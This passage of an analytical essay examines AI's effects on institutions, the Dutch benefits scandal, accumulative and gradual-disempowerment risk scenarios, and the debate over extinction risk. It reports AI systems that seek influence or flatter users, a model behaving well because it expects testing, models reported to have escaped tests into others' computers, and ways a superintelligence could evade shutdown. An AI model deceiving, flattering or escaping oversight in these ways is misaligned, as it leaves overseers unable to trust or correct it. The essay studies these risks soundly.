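The argument about short-circuited decisions has better support, some of it from the Dutch affair. Officials didn't know why the model had chosen a family, and families couldn't find out what they were accused of. Hartzog and Silbey overstate the model's role when they say in a footnote that AI falsely accused 30,000 Dutch parents. The model selected files, but officials made the accusations. Officials also refused to explain the accusations, though they could have done so without understanding the model, since a problem such as a missing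 signature is easy to describe.

Palmen's story partly supports their point about courage. She warned that the policy was unjust, which a risk model would never have done. But her warning was not enough, because her superiors could ignore it. An institution needs people who will object and somebody with the power and willingness to act on their objections.

### Perlman's reply

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026. According to the abstract reproduced in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he thinks they compare AI with institutions as they ought to work. Real courts are slow and expensive, and universities don't always encourage free inquiry. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may have to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help at all. Perlman wants people to examine each use of AI separately and weigh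 its drawbacks and benefits.

Horwitz points out that Perlman's law school is enthusiastic about AI, and that Perlman disclosed having used Claude to draft much of the reply. Neither fact makes Perlman's argument wrong. The Dutch and Australian cases support its main point, since the older institutions were clearly not ideal. Human officials enforced the all-or-nothing rule before the model was introduced, and human judges upheld it. Hartzog and Silbey themselves concede that institutions "have been fragile and ineffective for some time".

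Perlman's suggestion that AI could make institutions better needs its own evidence. A chatbot could plausibly have helped a Dutch parent write an appeal, but even a well-written appeal would have failed while the Council of State accepted the authority's reading of the law. A fair test would compare people who had AI help with similar people who had none, and count how many in each group won cases they deserved to win.

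Horwitz thinks that institutions were losing authority long before generative AI. He gives the example of the New York Times in 2020, when staff from other departments protested against the opinion editor, James Bennet, who later lost his job. Even readers who disagree with him about that episode can accept that distrust of institutions is older than ChatGPT. He thinks AI is speeding up a decline that had already begun, which seems closer to the evidence than the view that AI will destroy institutions or the view that it is a neutral tool.

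Horwitz also observes that the two sides have different attitudes to risk. Perlman proposes ordinary cost-benefit analysis, while Hartzog and Silbey call for precaution because they consider the danger catastrophic and irreversible. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether an institution that has gone wrong can be put right. Hartzog and Silbey doubt that safeguards would be enough. They discuss a proposal by Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson to allow AI in public bodies only if named people remain accountable and the staff who use it can check that it is working. The Dutch model would have failed at least the second test. Hartzog and Silbey reply that organisations weaken such rules whenever there is money to be made or a job to be finished quickly. The Dutch tax authority, which had to recover the cost of its own investigations, is a good example.

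### What it took to see the errors and reverse them

Both scandals ended because people outside the responsible department could discover the error and had the power to stop it. Courts were essential in Australia. Tribunal members had ruled against individual debts based on averaging, but the government did not appeal, so no higher court ruled on the question and the scheme continued for everyone else. The government stopped using averages as its only evidence in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a case in the Federal Court. One person's successful appeal therefore protects others only if the government changes how it treats them too.

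A Dutch court halted SyRI, a different system for detecting welfare fraud, on human rights grounds. In the childcare benefits scandal, the courts had long sided with the authority, so it fell to journalists and parliament to intervene. Even the members of parliament who brought down a cabinet had not seen all the documents. In the spring of 2026, the finance ministry rediscovered a "data vault" containing tens of millions of documents about the scandal, according to Nieuws.nl's *Twijfels in Kamer over onderzoek Financiën naar datakluis* (2026). The ministry had not shared sensitive documents from the vault with the parliamentary inquiry. Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet heeft spijt van niet eerder delen terugvinden 'datakluis'* (2026) reports that the cabinet did not tell parliament promptly about the discovery and said in August that it regretted this.

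Opposition parties want a criminal investigation. The junior finance minister, Eelco Eerenberg, has refused to report his own officials to the police while it is unclear whether they withheld documents on purpose, according to Nieuws.nl's *Eerenberg* (2026). On 4 December 2026, almost six years after the cabinet resigned, the government announced the release of a first set of documents about the vault in a letter reproduced in 1848.nl's *Openbaarmaking van documenten over de datakluis* (2026).

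Reversing an error also takes staff, money and good records. Dutch parents can ask a court to fine the government when it misses a deadline for deciding their claim, but in June 2026 the Council of State concluded that these penalties no longer work as an incentive. The government was already trying to go faster but did not have enough staff. It could still afford to pay and had to answer to voters, which might not be true of a state that no longer depended on its citizens.

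These conditions will be harder to meet if governments delegate more of the work. The Dutch model only selected which files to examine. An AI agent could now also read the documents, decide the case, write to the parent and answer the appeal. It could do this more accurately than the Dutch officials did, and might explain its decisions better. But if the policy were unjust, fewer employees would see how it affected families and be able to warn anyone.

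Amnesty International has called for a public register of the algorithms that Dutch public bodies use, and for a ban on self-learning ones in decisions with legal effects. A register would have let journalists learn of the risk model in 2013 rather than years later. The repayment rules did more of the damage, but they were already public, and a register of algorithms would not have covered them.

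## Could lesser harms add up to a catastrophe? Two scenarios and their critics

The Dutch parents eventually got compensation because journalists, members of parliament and voters still had some power over the government. Lesser harms could add up to an existential catastrophe if they permanently removed that power, or if they left society too weak to survive its next crisis. Researchers have worked out a scenario for each possibility, and a 2019 essay contains early versions of both.

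### Getting what you can measure

In his essay *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, wrote that an AI catastrophe would probably not involve a powerful, malicious system taking its creators by surprise, as people usually imagine. He was more worried about the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. To persuade Bob to vote for Alice, you can try different messages and see which ones work. Trial and error is little use for helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because you can't quickly check whether he decided well. Machine learning therefore helps much more with persuading Bob than with helping him decide.

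Many institutions have the same problem. A police force might be judged on how many complaints it gets and how safe people say they feel. Catching burglars improves both figures, but so do hiding failures and discouraging complaints, and a system that tries enough strategies will find these too. Christiano expects companies to make profits increasingly by manipulating customers and regulators, and legislators to pass laws that only seem to solve problems. This is Goodhart's law applied to a whole society. As in Bostrom's story, the cause is a wrong objective, but no single machine has to take over.

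In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", people would for a while notice what was happening and choose better measures. He thinks choosing them would eventually become too complicated for people, so they would use AI for that too, and that AI would also be pursuing something easy to measure. Meanwhile people would really be getting richer, and sensible observers would disagree about whether anything was wrong.

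The second half of the essay is about AI systems that seek influence because doing so helped them succeed in training. They behave well as long as that brings them more influence. That incentive disappears once society depends so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. Christiano expects the failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few systems go wrong and set off others.

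In 2021 he explained on the podcast AXRP why people might be unable to undo this. If they had delegated their work to 100 billion AI workers, they would have no other way to get it done, and the AI workers could stop them from reversing the change. Almost everyone doing anything in the world would also oppose reversing it, if the AIs are counted.

Facebook's ranking weights and ChatGPT's flattery are small examples of what the first half of the essay describes, though engineers could still correct both. The second half has less support, and Christiano himself says that any precise vision of a catastrophe is very unlikely to come true.

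### Kasirzadeh's perfect storm

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes between decisive and accumulative risk. In the decisive kind, one abrupt event ends or permanently cripples civilisation, and the paperclip maximiser is one of her examples. In the accumulative kind, many smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes an unrecoverable collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which individually trivial emissions add up to a significant total. The philosopher Toby Ord rules out accumulative risk by definition, because he counts only "a single decisive event" as an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh thinks this leads people to overlook dangers that build up slowly.

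Her example is a thought experiment set in 2040, called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Governments have tried a universal basic income, but companies resisted the taxes needed to pay for it properly. Criminals have hijacked household devices such as fridges and mirrors and use them to attack power grids. Fake recordings are so common that rational public debate is nearly impossible.

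These problems make one another worse. Someone who has been manipulated once becomes easier to manipulate again. When governments watch citizens more closely, the citizens resist, and the governments respond with more surveillance. People who believe they are being watched stop saying what they think, which presumably makes official mistakes harder to discover. Automated trading systems react to one another and magnify price swings, while the United States and China lead rival blocs with separate financial systems.

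Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them so divided that it is hard to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communications networks begin to fail. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The scenario explains convincingly how separate problems could turn a crisis into a much worse one, but less convincingly why the damage would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains why a collapse might be worldwide but not why the survivors couldn't rebuild, which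 Bostrom asks anyone proposing such a scenario to explain. COVID-19 is also an awkward example because the world's economy recovered from it.

The trigger is also surprisingly large. Kasirzadeh argues that even a modest shock could bring down a society that has become fragile enough, but simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster for a healthy one. Her "insecurity" category includes small laboratories that use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, and one of those pathogens might cause a catastrophe on its own. To attribute a catastrophe to accumulated harm, one would have to show that society could have survived the same attack in 2025.

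Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh accepts that the theory is complex but considers this an advantage, because real societies are complex too. She proposes monitoring for early warning signs and using simulations to refine the theory. This is sensible, but we can't use the theory to judge how close we are to the thresholds at which a society becomes fragile until somebody has found them.

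### Why the rate of repair matters

A simple illustration, with invented numbers, shows what accumulative risk depends on. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience, and a shock destroys it permanently if it reduces this to zero or below. Each year harms remove h points and repairs restore r points, up to a maximum of 100. If h is at least as large as r, resilience after t years is

R = 100 − (h − r)t.

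If harms remove 6 points a year and repairs restore 4, the society falls from 100 points to 50 in 25 years. A shock of 60 points at the beginning would have left it with 40, but the same shock now destroys it. If repairs restore 5 points a year, that shock becomes fatal only after 40 years. If they restore 6, the damage does not accumulate.

Even a very long list of harms therefore doesn't show that they will add up to a catastrophe, because that also depends on how quickly people put them right. OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days, while the Dutch government is still compensating parents more than five years after the cabinet resigned. Nobody has a unit for resilience or a figure for either rate, so the dispute over accumulative risk is largely about repair. Kasirzadeh expects a society's ability to correct itself to decline as the damage builds up, which would make things worse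 than in this illustration.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose the ability to repair things without any collapse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow and eventually irreversible loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state. They make six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
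2. People keep these systems on their side in two ways: explicitly, by acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of control will weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may be better than people at earning those rewards.
5. The systems affect one another, so a problem in one can make the others worse. A company can use its profits to influence the law, for example, and then use the law to increase its profits.
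6. If enough of these systems stop serving people, humanity will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes. People might eventually be unable even to keep themselves alive.

Explicit control includes votes, purchases, boycotts and strikes. Implicit control doesn't require anyone to intend it, and it is easy to overlook because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, nobody has ever seen a society without it. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and keep them productive, even if it doesn't care about them. A dictator needs soldiers and police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. You can buy a cup of coffee because other people want your money, and you probably have that money because somebody needed your work.

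The American economy still depends heavily on people, both as workers and as consumers. Payments for labour have made up about 60% of gross domestic product (GDP) for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. These shares can't be added together, because the first is a share of income and the second is a share of spending. If AI does most of the work, wages will shrink, and people will have less to spend unless they get money in some other way. Companies would then have less reason to produce what people want.

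For governments, the paper's main comparison is with states that live on oil revenue, which can more easily ignore their citizens because they need less tax from them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that taxes on AI profits could have the same effect elsewhere. The comparison is reasonable, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. Strong institutions may therefore protect people even when a state has another source of money, although Norway still needs its citizens to work.

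The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideologies that ruin their believers have tended to die out, because communities that adopted them lost out to other communities. If AI systems could produce and spread ideas among themselves, an ideology could survive even if it was disastrous for every human who believed it.

### Losing influence while getting richer

The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, but they control a shrinking share of the economy and make fewer of the important decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet even basic needs in an economy that looks prosperous.

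An invented example shows how a shrinking share of the economy could leave people without necessities. Suppose the economy produces 100 units a year and people control how 90 of them are spent. It then grows to 2,000 units, of which people control 180. They have twice as much as before, but their share has fallen from 90% to 9%. The smaller share hardly matters for things AI could make very cheap, such as films or medical advice, but it matters a great deal for land, because the Earth doesn't grow with the economy. If AI systems bid for land with the other 91%, people may be unable to afford enough land to live on, even though their income has doubled.

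Kulveit and colleagues count even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of human potential, because people could no longer direct the economy's resources towards their own ends. Sienicki and Sienicki set a stricter test, counting disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence over important decisions and have no realistic way of getting it back. A country that let AI run its railways but could remove it the next year would not meet that test.

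Researchers sometimes treat gradual disempowerment and Kasirzadeh's scenario as the same. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control as a build-up of disruptions that ends in a critical event, but illustrates it with AI taking people's jobs until they can't afford to survive. The two scenarios need different evidence because Kasirzadeh's collapse requires a shock, while gradual disempowerment could happen without one, even during an economic boom. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) compares the gradual disempowerment paper with earlier work by Bales, who distinguished AI systems that actively exercise power over people from systems that play the main part in deciding humanity's future. Relative disempowerment is closer to the second, since it doesn't require anyone to be oppressed.

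Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state may not keep one another in check, as they sometimes do now, because influence between them can do harm as easily as good. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to change both government policy and public attitudes. Solving a problem in one system can also create a new one in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can afford to live, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. In a follow-up post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit compares such proposals to a shell game because they keep moving the difficult part somewhere else.

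Still, moving a problem can be worthwhile. Most people have no say in how an AI company spends its profits, but in a democracy they have a vote. Paying everyone an income would give them more reason to defend that vote, and would also make losing it more dangerous.

### Protest, strikes and reversal

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that both scenarios leave out the people who would fight back. In Jedlička's view, the scenarios contain only positive feedback, which amplifies a change, and no negative feedback, which counteracts it, as a thermostat does when it turns off the heating in a warm room. In society, negative feedback includes protests, strikes, new laws and decisions to stop using a technology.

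Workers have often resisted technology that threatened their jobs. English textile workers known as Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that the workers AI threatens are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were. Workers might also protest against harms AI didn't cause, and the public may turn against AI if a company blames it for redundancies that resulted from bad management.

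Jedlička also doubts Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that disempowerment would be global, because countries differ so much in their laws and institutions. Some might protect jobs or restrict AI while others did neither. Large groups whose income depended on AI could come into conflict with groups that had lost their work or independence to it.

Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden change in society caused by the expectation of extremely powerful AI. It could happen before such AI exists, and could even prevent anyone from building it. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can cause the failure by making customers withdraw their money. A prediction that AI will take control could instead prevent that outcome, if enough people believe it and act in time.

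The criticism of Kasirzadeh is mostly fair. Her scenario includes protests and riots, but only as part of the breakdown, and citizens who resist surveillance face more of it. The criticism of Kulveit and colleagues is less fair, because they ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They argue that the obvious remedies may fail, and propose others, such as AI delegates that would represent people's interests. Christiano also considered resistance in 2019. He expected "significant populist pushes for reform", but thought that most would be badly directed, and that any state that slowed AI down would rapidly fall behind economically and militarily.

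The disagreement is easier to see if the rate of repair in the earlier illustration can change. Harms still remove 6 points of resilience a year, and a shock of 60 arrives after 25 years.

| Points repaired each year | Resilience after 25 years | After a shock of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 4 | 50 | Destroyed |
| 4% of the resilience that remains | 17 | Destroyed |
| 4, plus 1 for every 10 points lost so far | 81 | 21 points left |
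| Always 6 | 100 | 40 points left |

Repair begins at 4 points a year in each of the first three rows. If repair weakens as society does, as Kasirzadeh fears, hardly any resilience is left after 25 years. If people respond more strongly as things get worse, as Jedlička expects, resilience never falls below 80, because at that level they repair 6 points a year. To tell which of these will happen, we would need to know how repair changes under pressure as well as how well a society corrects its mistakes today.

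The best reply to Jedlička is that resistance has often worked because employers and governments needed the people who were resisting. A writers' strike hurts a film studio only if the studio can't make films without writers. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose their bargaining power as AI becomes able to replace their members. They also think governments could use AI to predict and suppress unrest, without relying on soldiers who might change sides. If so, repair might increase for some years and then fall when people needed it most.

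Some of Jedlička's own examples support this reply. He accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, even though employers still needed plenty of workers. He also accepts that an unsuccessful revolt can strengthen the people in power, and that gradual disempowerment could go on for a long time before unrest interrupted it. If the unrest turned into a civil war, that would be a further harm to repair.

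The reply shows that protest may stop working, but people could use their votes and bargaining power before it does. Kulveit and colleagues' argument therefore holds only if competition between countries is strong enough to defeat those that act early, or to stop them from acting. Such competition is a real obstacle, and it makes multinational companies hard to tax, but countries do sometimes agree to limit dangerous technologies.

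### Whether everyone would lose power

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), raises the different objection that somebody will own the AI. If machines do all the work and own nothing, people will no longer earn wages, and all income will go to the owners of capital. Ownership is very unequal, so Davidson thinks this could give a small number of people enormous power rather than disempower everybody.

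The leaders of the main AI companies and the most powerful states would also have good reasons not to let competition take away their control. They are few enough to negotiate, and honest AI systems would warn them of what was coming. Davidson accepts that all humans could lose power even if AI did what its developers wanted, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The post consists of rough notes written after a couple of days' reading, but the question about ownership is a good one. For most of humanity, though, it might make little difference whether a machine or a small group of people ruled them permanently, since either could be an existential catastrophe.

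David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, answered the point about ownership in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He said that before the Industrial Revolution the English aristocracy owned all the land and had all the political connections, yet it mostly missed out on the wealth that industry created. Owning capital may not protect people if the economy starts to depend on a different kind of capital. But the aristocrats didn't starve, so their example shows relative disempowerment and gives little reason to expect absolute disempowerment.

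Another of the paper's authors replied under Davidson's post that property rights are only as secure as the state that enforces them, and that people can own things in name without controlling them. The British tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king no longer has much say in what it collects or how the money is spent. A reader objected that kings had not lost their power gradually and peacefully. Charles I tried to overrule Parliament and was beheaded, and James II was overthrown. Later kings gave up power more quietly, partly because they knew what had happened to the earlier ones. This history fits Jedlička's view quite well, because the people losing power fought to keep it, but the kings still lost, so fighting doesn't guarantee that power stays where it was.

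Davidson also tried to make the strongest case for gradual disempowerment. In this version, AI systems don't seek power but don't fully serve their users either. People who hand over more decisions to AI get ahead of those who don't, and gradually adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. They choose AI systems that flatter them over ones that warn them, so companies stop offering the honest ones. Davidson found this more convincing than expected but still thought such an extreme outcome was unlikely. The scenario requires AI to stay slightly misaligned for many years, even though people could set millions of AI researchers to work on the problem.

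Davidson also argued that handing decisions to AI could be good for people if the AI really served their interests, since human leaders are often selfish or incompetent. Davidson's other point was that a slow problem gives people time to understand it and respond, so most of the work can wait. Waiting is reasonable if people can recognise the early stages and reverse them. Christiano doubted that people would recognise them, because he expected people to be getting richer at the time, and he thought they would eventually be unable to undo the changes.

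### Attempts to measure disempowerment

Measuring the early stages of gradual disempowerment could make them easier to recognise. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and the proportion of major company decisions made mainly by AI. They would also track how much popular culture comes from AI and how complicated laws are becoming, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, even for military AI alone, before researchers might be able to detect it by following changes over time.

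Wages are easy to measure but could be misleading. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has automated every task. The modest effects of AI on employment so far are therefore equally compatible with gradual disempowerment and with AI turning out like earlier technologies.

The largest attempt at measurement, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looks at individuals instead of whole societies. It analyses 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two work for Anthropic. The paper defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that they have false beliefs about it, make judgements that don't reflect their own values, or act against those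 values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has a satellite navigation device is not disempowered in this sense.

A conversation alone rarely shows what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". The second model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. That is a lenient test with so few levels, because a "moderate" rating that is off by one level still counts as a success.

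The most common severe problem was the potential for false beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations. In these, Claude might confirm that a user was the victim of a conspiracy, or invent information. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of this kind daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with under 1% of those about software.

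Some users had Claude write every message they sent to a romantic partner, including the emojis, and decide how many hours to wait before sending it. A few came back and said they regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that users had acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and against their own values in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, since many people who regret taking a chatbot's advice won't go back and tell it.

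Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and found that moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, especially after May 2025. They don't know why. Claude may have changed, but so may the kind of people who leave ratings, or how much they trust AI. Users gave a thumbs-up to these conversations more often than to others. This is the problem Christiano described, since a thumbs-up is easier to measure than a person's long-term interests. The ratings also suggest that people may not resist this kind of influence, because many like it.

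The study doesn't show whether humanity is losing control of its institutions. Someone could let Claude write all their love letters and still be able to vote, strike and sue the government. Someone else who had never used a chatbot could live under a government that no longer needed their taxes. Sharma and colleagues suggest how personal reliance on AI and a wider loss of control might be connected. Before people have to compete with AI working alone, they will compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects their human members' values less and less, the economy and culture could begin to drift away from human values even while people still do some of the work. To test this, researchers would have to compare the decisions such teams make with those the same people would have made without AI.

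## The dispute over which danger deserves attention

Comparisons of that kind take money and skilled staff, and so does research on keeping a misaligned AI from taking control. Researchers, politicians and journalists have argued publicly since 2023 about which danger should get more of that money and staff. They disagree about how likely each danger is and whether worrying about one makes people neglect the other.

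### The 2023 statement and the replies to it

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement. Its signatories wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. They included executives of AI companies and more than 100 professors of AI.

The editors of *Nature* replied the following month in an editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues summarise its two complaints in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). The first is that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race each other, which brings AI companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. The second is that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

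Four researchers, one of them a vice president at Google, made a longer case in Noema magazine that July. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues) argues that governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and people take cues from one another about what to worry about, so attention tends to concentrate on one issue. The researchers would rather that attention went to surveillance, disinformation, military misuse and the effects of AI on workers. They accept that flawed AI could kill millions, for instance if a government built it into a nuclear strike system. They don't want research on extinction from AI to stop, and object only to ranking that risk with pandemics and nuclear war.

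In their best example, the two aims conflict. Restricting the release of AI models and training data makes sense if the goal is to prevent an AI beyond human control, but it could also make it harder to see what companies are doing or to prevent monopolies.

Brauner and Chan (2023), two volunteers who had helped write the statement and collect signatures, answered the critics in the Time article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. They argue that present harms and extinction risk have common causes. One is that developers don't know how to make AI do exactly what they intend. For example, a health system used an algorithm that was meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most. The algorithm used past spending as a proxy for need, and because less money had been spent on Black patients, it underestimated their need. The other cause is competition without much accountability, which they think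 led Microsoft to rush out a Bing chatbot that threatened and insulted its users.

They propose public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits of AI companies, human oversight of critical decisions, and more money for research on safety and social effects. Audits most clearly serve both sides, since an auditor could look for racial bias and for signs that a model evades control. Human oversight is harder to get right. The Dutch officials, for example, couldn't see why a file had a high risk score.

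A shared cause also explains only some of the harms. Better methods for giving AI the right objective would have helped those patients, but would do nothing about an employer who stops hiring graduates or an operator who wants propaganda, because in those cases the AI already does what it is told. Kasirzadeh's way of reconciling the two camps doesn't depend on a shared technical cause. It treats social harms as possible steps towards an existential catastrophe.

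### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

To test each part of the distraction argument, Swoboda and colleagues set it out as premises and a conclusion. The argument is that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms because it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, lets companies turn the discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

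The researchers found little evidence for this. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. Executives have long been prominent in policy debates about their industries, and those in tobacco and energy usually played down the risks. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills about deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models.

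Swoboda and colleagues accept that there could be some trade-offs. Removing prejudice from training data, for example, might reduce discrimination without helping to prevent extinction. Their evidence also can't show what politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Team member Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 asking AI companies to pause for six months, so a test by people outside that campaign is useful.

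Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), published in PNAS. They registered their plans in advance. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, some about immediate harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and others about its benefits. All of them then said how worried they were about various dangers.

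The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which worried them much more to begin with. This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of concern to divide between dangers. It is weaker evidence about governments and universities, which do have to divide their resources. A regulator with ten staff, for example, can't assign all ten to both dangers. The distraction argument may therefore still be right about some budgets.

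### Human frailty and the chances to stop

Other critics say that AI is dangerous only when combined with familiar human faults, such as recklessness, greed, believing the hype and giving bad instructions. People already have good reasons to correct those faults, and if doing so would also prevent an AI catastrophe, there is little need for separate research on superintelligence.

Swoboda and colleagues think this is right about many serious risks, and Bostrom's own story begins with programmers who make a mistake. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because people may have to study extreme scenarios to find out which mistakes matter most. The argument also depends on the word "frailty", which is ambiguous. If it means ordinary carelessness, a disaster might happen without it, for instance when several teams each publish harmless results that are dangerous in combination. If it means any failure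 to foresee what will happen, then frailty causes every technological disaster, but knowing this would hardly help an engineer prevent one.

Human faults are also hard to correct. The Dutch ombudsman criticised the benefits system's treatment of parents in 2017, and the government is still dealing with their claims. If repairing a benefits system takes a decade, society shouldn't assume that it can fix greed and overconfidence before AI becomes much more powerful.

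The checkpoints argument is more hopeful about people. Steven Pinker gave the shortest version in *Enlightenment Now*, where his advice about an all-powerful, malevolent computer was "don't build one". Richards and colleagues argue that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and data centres, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep us alive until machines could do all the mining, shipping, building and repair. Robotics is advancing more slowly than software, and each step towards a fully automated economy would give people a chance to reconsider. They could also reconsider before giving an AI control of weapons.

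Swoboda and colleagues separate the chances people would have to stop a superintelligence before it exists from those they would have afterwards. They think the later chances are almost useless. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, hack into weapons systems and leave copies of itself in many places, so nobody could simply turn it off. The earlier chances are better, but people could use them only if they recognised that they were about to build something dangerous and agreed not to build it. Developers often can't predict what a new model will be able to do, and no leading AI company joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute asked for.

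Their answer about the later chances is less informative than it looks. A superintelligence is by definition far better than people at planning and persuasion, so it is unsurprising that it wins. The definition doesn't cover the earlier period, when an AI might be dangerous but still beatable. Richards and colleagues are more convincing about this period, since an AI that could break into every bank in the world still couldn't repair a power station without workers or robots.

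But people might not want to stop at the checkpoints. Companies are trying to automate as much of the economy as they can, so each step will look like progress to the people taking it. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their tests to add safeguards only after their models had broken out and got into other people's computers.

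### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools. They reject the picture of AI as a new species that people must either control or lose to, and they think superintelligence, as usually described, is incoherent. They still expect AI to become far more capable, and expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling it.

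Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades, which would give people time to adapt. Their prediction depends on how long it takes researchers to invent a method, companies to turn it into products, and customers to decide to use them and reorganise their work. A hospital might get an excellent scan-reading program in an afternoon, but it would still have to test the program, settle who is liable for mistakes and retrain its staff. The Danish finding that chatbots had barely affected earnings after two years supports this prediction, but the fall in young Americans' employment in jobs exposed to AI suggests that some effects arrive sooner.

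"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that the paperclip story misunderstands how organisations adopt technology. Organisations give a new system control of something important only after it has done well at something less important. The paper's example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would immediately turn it off and redesign it. On this view, nobody would put a machine with so little common sense in charge of a factory.

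This is a good answer to the version in which the machine misunderstands an instruction, because such mistakes are easy to see. It is less reassuring about a goal that is wrong only in situations the system hasn't yet met. The imaginary AI that ran a small paperclip factory well had the same goal as Bostrom's superintelligence, and its owner would have had good reason to give it more responsibility. A system might also behave well because it expects to be tested. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably treat this kind of deception as an engineering problem, but the experiments on o3 suggest that training by reward can make the deception worse.

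"AI as Normal Technology" argues that if AI is normal, the harms that deserve most attention are ones that earlier technologies also caused or worsened, including inequality, job losses in particular occupations, concentrated power, mass surveillance, and damage to public trust and the free press. To prepare for catastrophes, it mainly recommends resilience, the ability of society to absorb shocks from many sources. It also warns that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal. For example, a rule that let only three companies build powerful models would leave fewer people able to misuse them but give those companies enormous power.

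A politician could easily misuse this argument as a reason to do nothing. A reviewer for Jotwell points out that the argument doesn't apply to laws against present harms such as deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs.

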